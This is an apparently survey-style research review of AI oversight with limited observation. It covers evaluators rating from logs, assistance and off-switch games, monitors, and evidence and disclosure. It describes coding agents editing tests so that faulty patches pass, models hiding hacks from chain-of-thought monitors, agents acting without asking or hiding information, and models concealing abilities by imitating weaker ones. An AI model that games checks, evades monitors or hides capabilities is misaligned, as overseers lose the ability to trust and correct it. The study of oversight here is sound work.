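The ambiguity vanishes when the overlap contains only the zero change, which can happen even if some runs look the same. In the NumPy example, the evaluator can recognise a run that does nothing and one that tries to install NumPy without Python and fails. The difference between their ratings gives the penalty for a failure. The evaluator can also recognise a run that installs Python and then fails to install NumPy. Adding the penalty back to that run's rating gives the value of stopping after Python, although the log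 for stopping is ambiguous. The rating of that log and the evaluator's known belief then give the value of a quiet success. This works because rewards are assigned to states, and the same state appears in several runs.

Random noise in the view doesn't necessarily cause ambiguity. Under certain technical conditions, a rational evaluator's choices determine the returns even if the learner doesn't know which signals the evaluator received.

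In practice, nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues show that when the ambiguity vanishes, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred returns, and so a limited loss in the resulting policy. But the constant of proportionality depends on B and Γ and can be large. Suppose the value of a patch depends only on whether it is correct, and the supervisor thinks that 72% of passing patches and 70% of failing ones are correct. The learner has to infer the difference in value between correct and faulty patches from that gap of two percentage points. If it assumes 71% instead of 72% for passing patches, it will overestimate the difference in value by a factor of two.

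### An evaluator who knows the policy

A competent evaluator might notice what the agent was learning and adjust the ratings. Lang and colleagues prove that an evaluator who knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly gives every policy an average rating equal to its true average return. Such an evaluator wouldn't need to look at the work, but they consider this case unrealistic.

The patch example is consistent with the theorem. Once the agent edits the tests for every faulty patch, a supervisor who knows this lowers the rating of a passing report from 0.29 to −0.67 and raises the rating of a failing report to 1. The average rating stays at −0.50 per patch, which is the true average both before and after the change. If training compared complete policies by their average ratings, the agent would gain nothing by editing the tests.

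However, reinforcement learning usually adjusts an agent according to how individual runs score. Before the agent changes, a faulty patch gets 0.29 with a passing report and −2.33 with a failing one. Editing the tests so that a faulty patch passes therefore raises that run's score, even if the supervisor knows exactly how often the agent does it. As editing spreads, the supervisor trusts passing reports less and the gain shrinks. If editing has no downside for the agent and the supervisor always knows the current rate, the gain disappears only when the agent edits the tests for about 79% of the patches that would otherwise be in C. At that point, 70% of passing patches and 70% of failing ones are correct, so the report no longer helps the supervisor judge whether a patch is correct, even though the supervisor has been right about the averages throughout.

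A real supervisor would also have to find out that the agent had changed. The pass rate could rise because the agent edits tests more often or because it has become better at fixing bugs. Reviewing a random sample of passing patches in full would show which. Lang and colleagues likewise suggest combining a few labor-intensive evaluations based on full observation with many easier ones based on partial observation. They also suggest letting evaluators ask the model about what they can't see, though that requires a way to get truthful answers.

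### Modelling beliefs about features

Modelling an evaluator's view is hard partly because people don't assign probabilities to complete runs, which may include thousands of commands. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes instead that people think in terms of *features*, general properties of a run such as whether a program works. The true return is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by how much the evaluator values it. The evaluator's rating is the same sum, but with the strengths the evaluator believes are present.

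This also covers evaluators who see everything but can't judge it, such as someone who reads an attempted proof but can't tell whether it is correct. The learner can handle both kinds of error the same way, by treating the feedback as a response to what the evaluator thought had happened. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. Given the information that these viewers thought the hand was holding the ball, a learner could infer that they valued grasping and assign reward to it.

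The ambiguity provably disappears if the beliefs that evaluators form across all observations *span* the combinations of features that can occur. This means that a weighted sum of those beliefs, with positive or negative weights, can reproduce each such combination.

Suppose the only features of a patch are being correct and being faulty. After a passing report, the supervisor believes the patch is correct with probability 6/7 and faulty with probability 1/7. After a failing report, the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. These two beliefs span both features, so the learner can work out the value of each feature from the supervisor's ratings. The ratings differ by 2.62, and a passing patch is 52 percentage points more likely to be correct, so a correct patch must be worth 5 more than a faulty one. The learner can then give a faulty patch the same low reward whether or not the agent edited the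 tests, so editing them no longer increases the agent's reward.

However, applying this reward requires knowing which patches are correct, which the supervisor can't see. Belief modelling uses feedback based on mistaken beliefs to infer what people want, but it doesn't supply the facts about each run.

No one has a complete list of the features people care about, either. Lang and Forré therefore allow the learner to use a substitute for the true model if it meets two requirements. The substitute must *cover* the true model, meaning it can represent every pattern of returns and ratings that the true model could produce, and its beliefs must leave no ambiguity. These requirements can conflict. A model that gives each of the four kinds of patch its own feature could represent any values, but it brings back the ambiguity between a real fix and edited tests.

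Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal representations of a large AI model. Existing tools translate such representations linearly into concepts people can understand, and the theory also requires a linear translation. Lang and Forré present the proposal as preliminary and have not tested it.

### Rewards that leave something out

A reward can also be wrong because it omits something people care about, whether or not they could have seen it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) study a robot that can trade one attribute of the world for another. People value all the attributes, but the robot's reward includes only some of them and increases with each one included. If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could give up some of that attribute for more of a rewarded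 one.

For example, suppose a coding agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide between speed and readability, and its reward depends only on speed. It will eventually put no effort into readability. Its users may be happy at first because the program gets faster, but the lost readability can eventually outweigh the gain in speed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions that guarantee a loss. One of them is that the attribute left out of the reward can fall low enough.

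Lang and colleagues note that a reward based on a limited view might omit attributes in this way. But an evaluator can also penalise something unseen if the log makes it likely. The suspicious evaluator in the CUDA example did this, which led to a different kind of mistake.

Including every attribute does not guarantee a good outcome either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends this framework to agents that care about all the same attributes as people do, and finds conditions under which their goals can still be catastrophic. In a simpler example from the paper, the agent most values the state that people value least. The probabilities of different states fluctuate under weak optimisation, but concentrate on that worst state as optimisation gets stronger. A trial with little optimisation might therefore give no clear warning.

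Sometimes the missing information is about the future. *RLHS* (2025), a method that simulates later consequences for use in RLHF, addresses evaluators who mispredict what will happen after they give their rating. A user may approve of advice that sounds helpful and learn that it was bad only after acting on it. The paper distinguishes this problem from the one Lang and colleagues study, in which evaluators lack information about a run that has already finished. Showing the user every detail of the agent's work would not help if the relevant events had yet to happen.

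### Evidence from trained models

Experiments with simulated evaluators show the predicted effect most clearly, because the experimenters decide what the evaluator sees. Lang and Forré describe one in which the evaluator could tell that an agent had reached a goal, but not whether it was the good goal, a diamond, or the bad one, a ghost. The agent learned to approach the ghost. In another, a language model changed a file without the evaluator's knowledge, so the evaluator believed the model had completed a checklist.

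The best-known evidence with human evaluators comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which compared people's judgments of a model's work with the correct answers, before and after training. On a programming task, the model learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed all the tests the evaluators had designed. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people usually check for. These programs belong in B even though the agent never touched the tests.

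Wen and colleagues used standard training methods, whereas earlier experiments had used rewards that were deliberately easy to exploit. They also warn that a method's success at detecting deliberately planted deception doesn't reliably predict whether it will detect deception that arises by itself. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a limited view from the effects of limited time or skill, since people reading an unfamiliar program are limited in all three.

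*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in ordinary language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On a benchmark about shopping advice, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked became substantially more common. The increases were smaller on a second benchmark, about political neutrality: about 9.8% for weasel words, 6.1% for empty rhetoric, and about 4% each for unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with true statements). This difference suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

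Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it can greatly widen a supervisor's view. During one training run, OpenAI used a language model to monitor an agent for *reward hacking*, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. OpenAI reports in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that a monitor performed much better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. This advantage may disappear if training also penalises what the agent writes in its reasoning.

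*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accidental test of feedback from a partial view, a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, and someone reading only the reasoning might have taken this for success. But the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

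Hacking probably became more common too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports a 26% increase in solution characteristics associated with hacking. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end, so its reasoning remained useful to a monitor, but less so than before.

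The run was small and not part of any production model, and Google analysed it after the fact. But in a similar run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the change in the first run.

Li, Liu and colleagues tried to counter these incentives by adding a monitor to training, which reads the entire run and is rewarded for exposing deception. A separate verifier checks each accusation and penalises the agent if it confirms the deception. They prove that, with a perfect verifier, honest behaviour does better than any dishonest policy if the expected penalty for that policy exceeds the extra advantage it gets from the evaluator's errors. In the CUDA example, where half of the runs end in a hidden failure and the average advantage is 1.5, meeting this condition would require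 a penalty of more than 3 per hidden failure. However, a penalty of just over 2 would be enough, because a hidden failure is rated only 2 points higher than an open one.

In tests on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the approach reduced deception in a role-playing task by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative. It also improved honest task success by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% on a shopping task. The gains persisted when the monitor was a notably weaker model than the agent. The verifier can make errors, as long as they are small enough that a true accusation still earns more than a false one. The monitor also needs a record of the whole run, so the method doesn't protect against anything the record leaves out.

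These studies mostly compare behaviour before and after training, which does not separate the effect of a limited view from the other effects of training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If a coding agent edits tests more often after training, such measurements might show how much of the increase came from the supervisor's limited view and how much from other pressures, such as tests that no correct patch could pass.

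## Agents that share the supervisor's goals but hold private information

An agent trained on a supervisor's approval may learn to look good instead of doing good work. Sharing the supervisor's goals exactly would remove that incentive, but the agent would still see things the supervisor does not. Researchers study this case with *assistance games*, in which a human and an AI assistant receive the same payoff and each may know something the other doesn't. Even with a shared payoff, the best joint plan sometimes has the assistant act without permission or hide something from the human.

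### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot, like the human, aims to maximize the human's payoff. It is considering an action worth *U* to the human, but only the human knows *U*. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch it off.

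A human who never makes mistakes allows the action exactly when *U* is positive, so waiting is never worse than the robot's other options. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The expected payoff is 8 if it acts at once and 9 if it waits, because the human blocks the action when it would do harm. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the rule that free information never has negative value, since the robot learns the sign of *U* from the human's decision.

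The argument depends on the human's competence. If the human in this example makes the wrong decision more than 10% of the time, the robot does better by acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. A robot that is certain of *U* has nothing to learn from the human, so it has no reason to risk even a small chance of human error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, likewise find that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

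### Deleting files

In the original game, the robot has no private information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see something the other cannot. In its main example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The agent has code that works on only one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and the two cannot exchange messages. The table gives the payoff if the code runs; otherwise, the payoff is 0.

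| User sees | Agent sees legacy code | Agent sees modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits for permission, the user learns nothing about the code. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the user allows it only on version 2.0. The overall expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The agent can do better by running legacy code at once and waiting only when the code is modern. The user still blocks the code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The code then runs in every situation except the one that would crash the computer, and the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal plan. An agent that never waited could get at most 1/2, and two players who shared everything they knew would get 2.

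This agent has exactly the same goals as the user, but in a quarter of all cases it runs legacy code on version 2.0, which a fully informed user would have blocked. A user who finds that the agent ran code without asking therefore can't conclude that it has different goals.

The example isn't very sensitive to small differences in goals, either. Suppose the agent also valued running code for its own sake, with a private bonus each time it did so. If the user's rule stayed the same, the agent would still ask about modern code unless the bonus exceeded 5. Garber and colleagues assume that asking doesn't reduce the agent's payoff, but in this example the agent would keep asking about modern code as long as each request reduced its payoff by less than 2.5.

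### When one side knows everything the other knows

Garber and colleagues call the agent's observations *redundant* if they depend on the situation only through what the human sees, which makes them a garbling of the human's observations. In that case, there is an optimal plan in which the agent always defers, because the human could imitate any decision the agent might make. If the human's observations are redundant instead, there is an optimal plan in which the agent never defers. Both results hold even if neither the human nor the agent sees the whole situation.

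This explains the original off-switch game, where the human knows *U* and everything the robot knows. It also explains why neither extreme is best in the file-deletion game, where each side knows something the other doesn't. The payoff would rise to 2 if either side could tell the other what it knows. The agent could decide alone if the user told it the version number, or always leave the decision to the user if it told the user the type of code.

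The second half of the result poses a problem for human oversight. Suppose a supervisor sees only a test report, while the coding agent has both the report and the full record of its work. If the agent also knows exactly what the supervisor wants, it has no reason under the theory to ask for approval. Any reason to require approval must then come from something the model leaves out, such as doubts about the agent's goals or competence. An agent that is unsure what the supervisor wants can still learn something by asking.

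### Why better information can reduce deference

Telling the human more does not always make the agent defer more. Garber and colleagues prove this with a variant of the file-deletion game that has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

| Version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that the user sees only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is for the agent to always wait and for the user to allow the code only on version 2.0. Its expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

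Now suppose the user sees the full number. The best plan is for the agent to run type A code at once and wait only with type B, which the user allows on versions 1.1 and 2.0. The payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3, but the agent asks only half the time.

The payoff improves because, with the full version number, the user and agent can arrange for the code to run in every situation except the one worth −5. This requires type A code to run on version 1.0 and type B code not to. The user can't tell the types apart, so the agent has to run type A code without asking. If the agent always asked first, the user would block type A code on version 1.0 as well, and the best payoff would be 7/6. When the user saw only the first digit, this arrangement was impossible because neither could distinguish version 1.0 from 1.1.

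Giving the agent less information can reduce deference too. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, an agent fixes bugs for a programmer whose skill it does not know. If the agent can tell whether the program has few, some or many bugs, it asks before acting unless there are many. If it can't distinguish some from many, it asks only when there are few, and the payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

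Limited messages from the agent can have the same effect. An agent with only two messages may use them to distinguish the two cases where the human's judgment matters most, and act alone in a third. In Garber and colleagues' example, the agent can do equally well by always deferring and using its messages differently. But raising one payoff slightly makes the plan that includes acting alone better, so their conclusion holds. An agent with enough messages to report everything it saw can defer every time without doing worse.

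How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it cooperates with a supervisor. But Garber and colleagues leave open how common such cases are in practice. They also warn that the payoff in a model may omit things people care about, including the ability to stop an agent, so the plan with the highest payoff might not be the one people would want.

### What counts as more information for two people

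In all these examples, more information never lowers the best joint payoff. This is true in general, but the theorem depends on a careful definition of "more". Garbling a signal never adds information for a single decision maker, but it can when there are two, if the noise carries information from one to the other.

Garber and colleagues therefore use *coordinated garblings*, which add noise to each person's signal without using what the other person saw. The noise in the two signals may depend on a shared random draw, such as a coin flip, as long as the draw is independent of the situation. A 2010 theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya implies that a coordinated garbling can turn one pair of views into another if and only if the first pair's best joint payoff is at least as high as the second's for every prior and every set of payoffs.

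A small example shows that an arbitrary garbling of what the human and agent jointly observe can raise their payoff. Two digits are each equally likely to be 1 or 2. Acting is worth 2 if the digits differ and −1 if they match, and not acting is worth 0. If the human sees the first digit and the agent sees the second, the best they can do is act unless both digits are 2, for an expected payoff of 3/4. If instead the human sees only whether the digits differ and the agent sees nothing, the human can choose correctly every time, and the expected payoff rises to 1.

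The second pair of views contains less information overall, because anyone who knew both digits could work out whether they differ, but knowing only whether they differ wouldn't reveal the digits. However, the human's new signal is computed from both digits, so this apparent loss of information tells the human something about the agent's digit.

The theorem also assumes that the human takes account of what the agent's choices reveal. In the file-deletion game, the agent asks only about modern code, so the user can infer from a request that the code is modern. The user would make the same choices without this inference, but in other cases, a human who ignores what the agent's choices reveal can do worse with better information.

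| Human sees | Agent sees A | Agent sees B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose all six situations are equally likely and the human judges each request by the average payoff in the row. If the human can't distinguish row 1 from row 2, the average over both rows is 1/4, so the human allows the action in either. The agent asks when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, for an expected payoff of (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. If the human can distinguish all three rows, the average in row 2 is −1/2, so the human blocks the action in that row and the expected payoff falls to 1/3. The agent would have asked about row 2 only when the action was worth 2, but the human judged the request as if A and B were still equally likely.

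Garber and colleagues think a human who follows a fixed rule may be more realistic than an optimal one. Experiments with games suggest that people who can't agree on a plan in advance usually reason only one or two steps ahead about what others will do. With such a human, giving the agent better information never lowers the payoff, because the agent can treat the human's rule as part of its environment. But the agent may have a reason to show the human less information.

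### When a helpful agent hides information

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) studied agents that affect what the human sees. They call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate payoff but given the human a strictly more informative signal in Blackwell's order. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the agent's policy can assign correct probabilities to the possible situations even when the agent interferes.

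An agent with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human observes. In one example, the agent installs the CUDA toolkit on a machine that keeps no log by default. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the human's best choice is to skip the experiment, which is worth 0. If the agent turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a success, for an average of 1/2. The best agent therefore turns logging on, unlike the agent trained on ratings in the last section, which learned to hide its errors.

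Emmons and colleagues find three incentives to interfere, all of which can arise when the agent and the human have the same goals.

An agent can hide part of what the human sees in order to tell the human something. Suppose the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions and picks one to install, but only the agent knows which versions are compatible with the other software. If two of the five versions are compatible, a human who picks at random succeeds 40% of the time. If the agent can affect only the list, it should remove the incompatible versions so that any choice succeeds. It wouldn't need to do this if it could send unlimited messages without burdening the human, but Emmons and colleagues point out that real messages take time to read and may be misunderstood.

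An agent may have an incentive to disguise a human's options to learn what the human wants. For example, a human chooses between two computers, and the agent will later have to choose one for the human. Both computers are designed for ordinary processing, so the choice won't reveal whether the human prefers machines with graphics processors. The agent can find out by making one look like a graphics machine. The human and the agent could instead agree that picking the first computer means a preference for graphics machines, but people are unlikely to choose a computer they like less just to send a message. The agent would have no incentive to disguise a computer if the human could state preferences directly.

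**Preventing mistakes.** Suppose a human must choose between two settings for a command. The better setting is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. A full manual page gives each setting's exact value, while a short summary only identifies the better setting. The human chooses by the same formula as the evaluator who compared logs in the last section, so mistakes are rarer when β or the expected difference in value is larger. With β = 1, the average payoff is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the full page, so the agent should provide the summary.

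This last result depends on how error-prone the human is. With β = 0.1, the full page is better, at 2.60 against 2.39, because it helps the human avoid mistakes when the stakes are high. A long manual may well cause more mistakes because it is hard to read, but the formula ignores page length, so that doesn't explain the difference here.

### Judging the whole policy

Removing versions from a list loses information when the action is considered alone. But if the human knows that the agent removes exactly the incompatible versions, the human can tell from the shorter list which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition that applies to policies. A policy interferes if another policy would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate payoffs but give strictly more information to a human who knows which policy the agent follows.

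Under this definition, every assistance game has an optimal plan without interference. The main idea of the proof is the imitation argument from Blackwell's theorem. If an optimal plan interferes, the agent can switch to a more informative policy, and the human can add noise to the new signal to recreate the old one, then act as before and get the same payoff. The full proof also has to rule out an endless series of ever more informative policies.

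The theorem does not cover a human who won't follow the optimal plan. The agent that disguises a computer to learn the human's preferences and the one that provides a summary to prevent mistakes interfere under both definitions. The theorem also does little to reassure a human who doesn't know the agent's policy, because a list with the incompatible versions removed might look just like one from an agent that removed the versions it didn't want the human to choose. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could tell users when they have hidden something and let users see it anyway.

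Emmons and colleagues used a simulation to study the benefits and drawbacks of hiding information. A human chooses one of five products, each with two qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1 and a value equal to their sum. The human sees only the first quality, while the agent sees the second quality of some or all of the products and can hide products from the human. The agent hides those with the lowest second quality, counting any it can't see as 0.5. They ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

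When the human chose almost at random, the agent did best by hiding four products, which meant making the choice itself. When the human was more reliable, hiding too many products made less use of what the human knew. Hiding products only did harm if the agent had no private information, and it became more useful as the agent could see more.

We can calculate the averages exactly for a human who always picks the visible product with the highest first quality.

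| Products hidden | Agent sees no second qualities | Agent sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

If the agent could tell the human all five second qualities, the average would be 1.48. Hiding two or three products achieves a little over half of the improvement that telling the human everything would bring.

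### A warehouse robot that does not ask

The agents discussed so far acted alone or hid information because doing so improved the result. An agent may also fail to report a problem because it expects the supervisor to ignore the warning. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator on the floor can't see. The robot doesn't know how much the operator values speed and safety, but she does.

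If the shelf is sound, the retrieval is worth 430 to the operator on average. If the bracket is damaged, it is worth −840 on average, because there is a 70% chance that the stack topples (a loss of 1,000) and a 20% chance that the robot drops the item (a loss of 700). In the remaining 10% of cases, little happens.

The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard like this, so she expects the retrieval to be worth 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 49 and is willing to trust the robot. The robot can go ahead or ask for a review, but asking lowers the payoff by 100. If the operator treats the request as routine, she will still expect 49 and let the robot proceed. Asking would then lower the payoff without changing what happens, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack probably falls.

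Now suppose the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. When the robot asks, the operator can infer that the retrieval is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the operator would object to the hazard, so asking in a dangerous case gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Since 30% of retrievals are dangerous, the average gain over all retrievals is 96.

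With this understanding, asking is worthwhile if the chance that the operator would object is above 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold doesn't depend on how common hazards are; their frequency affects only how often the robot has to ask. Without the understanding, the operator intervenes only if she thinks hazards occur more than 34% of the time, so she is more likely to ignore the rare warnings of a robot with a good safety record.

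The operator's response depends on the robot not asking too often. If it asked about every shelf, a request would carry no information and she would again expect 49. Tong suggests designing the interface so that requests are rare or their meaning is clear. The operator also needs a reason to believe the request, and in this example she has one: both get the same payoff, so the robot has no reason to mislead her.

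The operator could also learn from experience. In this example, a sound shelf never leads to a toppled stack or a dropped item, so either accident would show her that the robot's proposal was dangerous. When the bracket is damaged, one of these accidents happens 90% of the time, but the harm is serious. Tong also considers an operator who takes account of a request only from the next round on. The robot can then accept a lower payoff now, making a request that she ignores this round, in order to change what she does later. This is better than never asking when the chance that she would object is above 12% divided by the discount factor, the weight on a payoff one round later. Nobody has yet worked out the best combination of the two approaches.

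The failure arises partly because the robot in this model can only go ahead or ask. In the original off-switch game, it could also switch itself off. Here, switching off would be better than going ahead unless the other type of operator, who doesn't object to the hazard, would gain more than 840 from the dangerous retrieval.

Tong points out that software agents can face the same problem. A coding agent might find that a change to the login system will cause failures under heavy use, while a nontechnical chief executive sees only a sensible improvement.

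### If the assumptions fail

All these results assume that the human and the agent share payoffs, know the rules of the game, and can settle on a good joint plan. These are strong assumptions, and dropping one can reverse a conclusion.

Shared payoffs are less reassuring when a third party is involved. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) studies an AI that advises a defender against an attacker. Even if the AI shares the defender's goal, its presence can leave the defender worse off, because the attacker expects the advice and changes strategy. Something similar can happen in trade. Suppose an item is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 to a seller, and is always worth 2 more to a buyer. If neither knows its value, both gain 1 on average from a sale at 6. If the buyer hires an expert, the seller can expect the buyer to accept that price only when the item is worth 10 to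 the seller, so the seller will refuse to sell at 6. The theorem that more information never hurts applies to the human and the agent together, but it doesn't cover how other people may react to them.

The agent's goals may also differ from the human's. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), which introduced the choice between acting and asking that Tong builds on, allows the two players to have different payoffs. It gives conditions under which the agent can't gain from acting more independently if doing so harms the human. The main condition is that when either player changes policy, that player's payoff changes by the same amount as a single function common to both players. Overman and Bayati also assume that asking is a burden for the agent. They treat these conditions as requirements for the interface's designer. In a test with simulated software tools, two language models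 learned the roles of agent and supervisor, and safety violations fell. However, the model in the paper does not include private information like the warehouse robot's.

The remaining assumption is that each side understands what the other's actions mean. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows how a robot can go wrong if it takes a human's actions at face value. The human and the robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and only the human knows which. Two blocks are already in place. The human adds the third and the robot adds the last. The third block must go on the side for the first shape, but can go on the side or on top for the second.

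Suppose the robot starts with a 25% belief that the human wants the first shape. If the human places a block on the side, a robot that assumes the human is working alone raises this to only 40%, because half of the people building the second shape would do the same. It therefore finishes the second shape. A block on top would lead to the same result, so the human has no way to get the first shape. A robot that expects the human to communicate takes a block on the side to mean the first shape, since someone who wanted the second would have put the block on top to make that clear.

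The table shows how often the robot builds the wrong shape if its initial belief is accurate.

| Robot's reading of the human's move | Human acts as if working alone | Human chooses moves to be understood |
|---|---|---|
| At face value | 25% | 25% |
| As a message | 37.5% | 0% |

Interpreting the human's moves as messages works perfectly if the human intends them as messages, but otherwise works worse than taking them at face value. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough to reach the best joint plan in games where each goal can have its own action. They also argue that a robot that responds more strongly to human actions leaves people with more control, even if its model of people is inaccurate. The human in the first column could at least get either shape by learning to put the block on top for the second.

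In larger games, finding the best joint plan may take too much computation. Garber and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard even in their one-round game, and Emmons and colleagues note that longer assistance games are harder still. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers efficient methods for the human and the assistant to learn a nearly optimal plan through repeated interaction. Both must follow the prescribed methods, so the same guarantee would not cover a supervisor who sticks to old habits.

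## Adding observers, debaters and questions

A supervisor who cannot tell two situations apart can add another observer or ask someone who has the missing information. Often that is the agent being supervised, which may have reasons to withhold the information or lie. How much the supervisor learns from asking depends largely on how much of the answer they can check.

### Combining observers

Observers who pool everything they see can separate two situations if and only if at least one of them can. An added observer therefore helps only by separating a pair that none of the others can. In the patch example, the file record separates A from B and the server report separates C from D, which is why each raised the value of the test report earlier. The test report, file record and server report together distinguish every situation.

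A second program that runs the same tests would add nothing. Mahran concludes that a group of monitors of any size needs members that draw different distinctions. This applies to noiseless views. If observers make independent random mistakes, even identical observers can correct each other's errors.

An observer that is useless alone can still be useful when combined with another. Suppose a monitor raises a flag when anything irregular happens, such as an edit to the tests or a server failure, but does not show what happened. Its cells are {B, D} and {A, C}. Patches with a flag are correct 50% of the time and patches without one 75% of the time, both below the 80% needed for approval, so a supervisor who sees only the flag rejects everything. But the flag and the test report together separate all four situations. For example, a pass without a flag can only be A, and a pass with a flag can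 only be B. Adding the flag raises the payoff from 0.20 with the report alone to 0.70, the maximum possible.

This works only if someone sees both signals. Suppose one person reads the report, another sees the flag, and a patch needs both votes. If they vote in a way that lets both A and D through, they also let B and C through. The best they can do is approve A alone, for a payoff of 0.60.

The agent may also control one of the channels. Mahran proves that if the evaluator checks the channels against each other, the agent can hide a distinction only if none of the other channels shows it. Suppose the agent can write anything in the test report but cannot change the file record or the server report. In B, the file record shows the edit whatever the agent writes. In C, the agent can report a pass, and the other two channels look the same as they do in A. The supervisor could fix this by running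 the tests on a machine the agent cannot reach.

### What a passed test shows

An evaluator may also want to know what the agent itself can tell apart, for example whether it can recognise a certain kind of security flaw. Mahran studies this with an "echo test", in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from that input.

Suppose the evaluator can tell red from blue but not light shades from dark ones. A system that cannot tell red from blue must fail on one of them. A system that can tell them apart is able to pass, even if it also sees shades, because it can ignore the shades. If the evaluator tries every input, a pass therefore shows that the system makes at least the evaluator's distinctions, but it does not rule out finer ones.

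A model that draws every distinction a weaker model draws can in principle hide its extra ability by copying the weaker model's behaviour exactly, and then no test of behaviour can tell the two apart. Looking for concealment among the models that fail the echo test would be worse than guessing, because models that really lack one of the evaluator's distinctions all fail, while a concealer passes if it perfectly imitates a model equal to the evaluator. Similarly, testing a model on two inputs will expose a false claim that it can tell them apart, but may not expose a false denial, because the model can treat the two alike.

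These results show that a perfect imitation exists, but not that a real model could find one. The imitator must also know how the evaluator views the situation, and the evaluator may detect a clumsy imitator. Even so, a supervisor who tests only behaviour cannot rule out that the agent knows more than its behaviour reveals.

### Evidence and claims

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods may end up revealing it even when it is poor. Suppose quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. If every seller kept quiet, the price would be 2.5, so sellers with quality 3 or 4 would gain by showing proof. Buyers would then expect a silent seller to have quality 1 or 2 and pay 1.5, so sellers with quality 2 would show proof too. Only sellers with quality 1 have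 no reason to, so buyers can infer that a silent seller has quality 1.

A supervisor can use the same reasoning to tell A from B. Suppose a coding agent acts to get its patches approved and can attach an unforgeable record of its file edits. If the supervisor rejects every passing patch without the record, the agent will attach it in A. In B, the supervisor will reject the patch with or without the record. This works even if the agent is dishonest and no engineer opens the test file.

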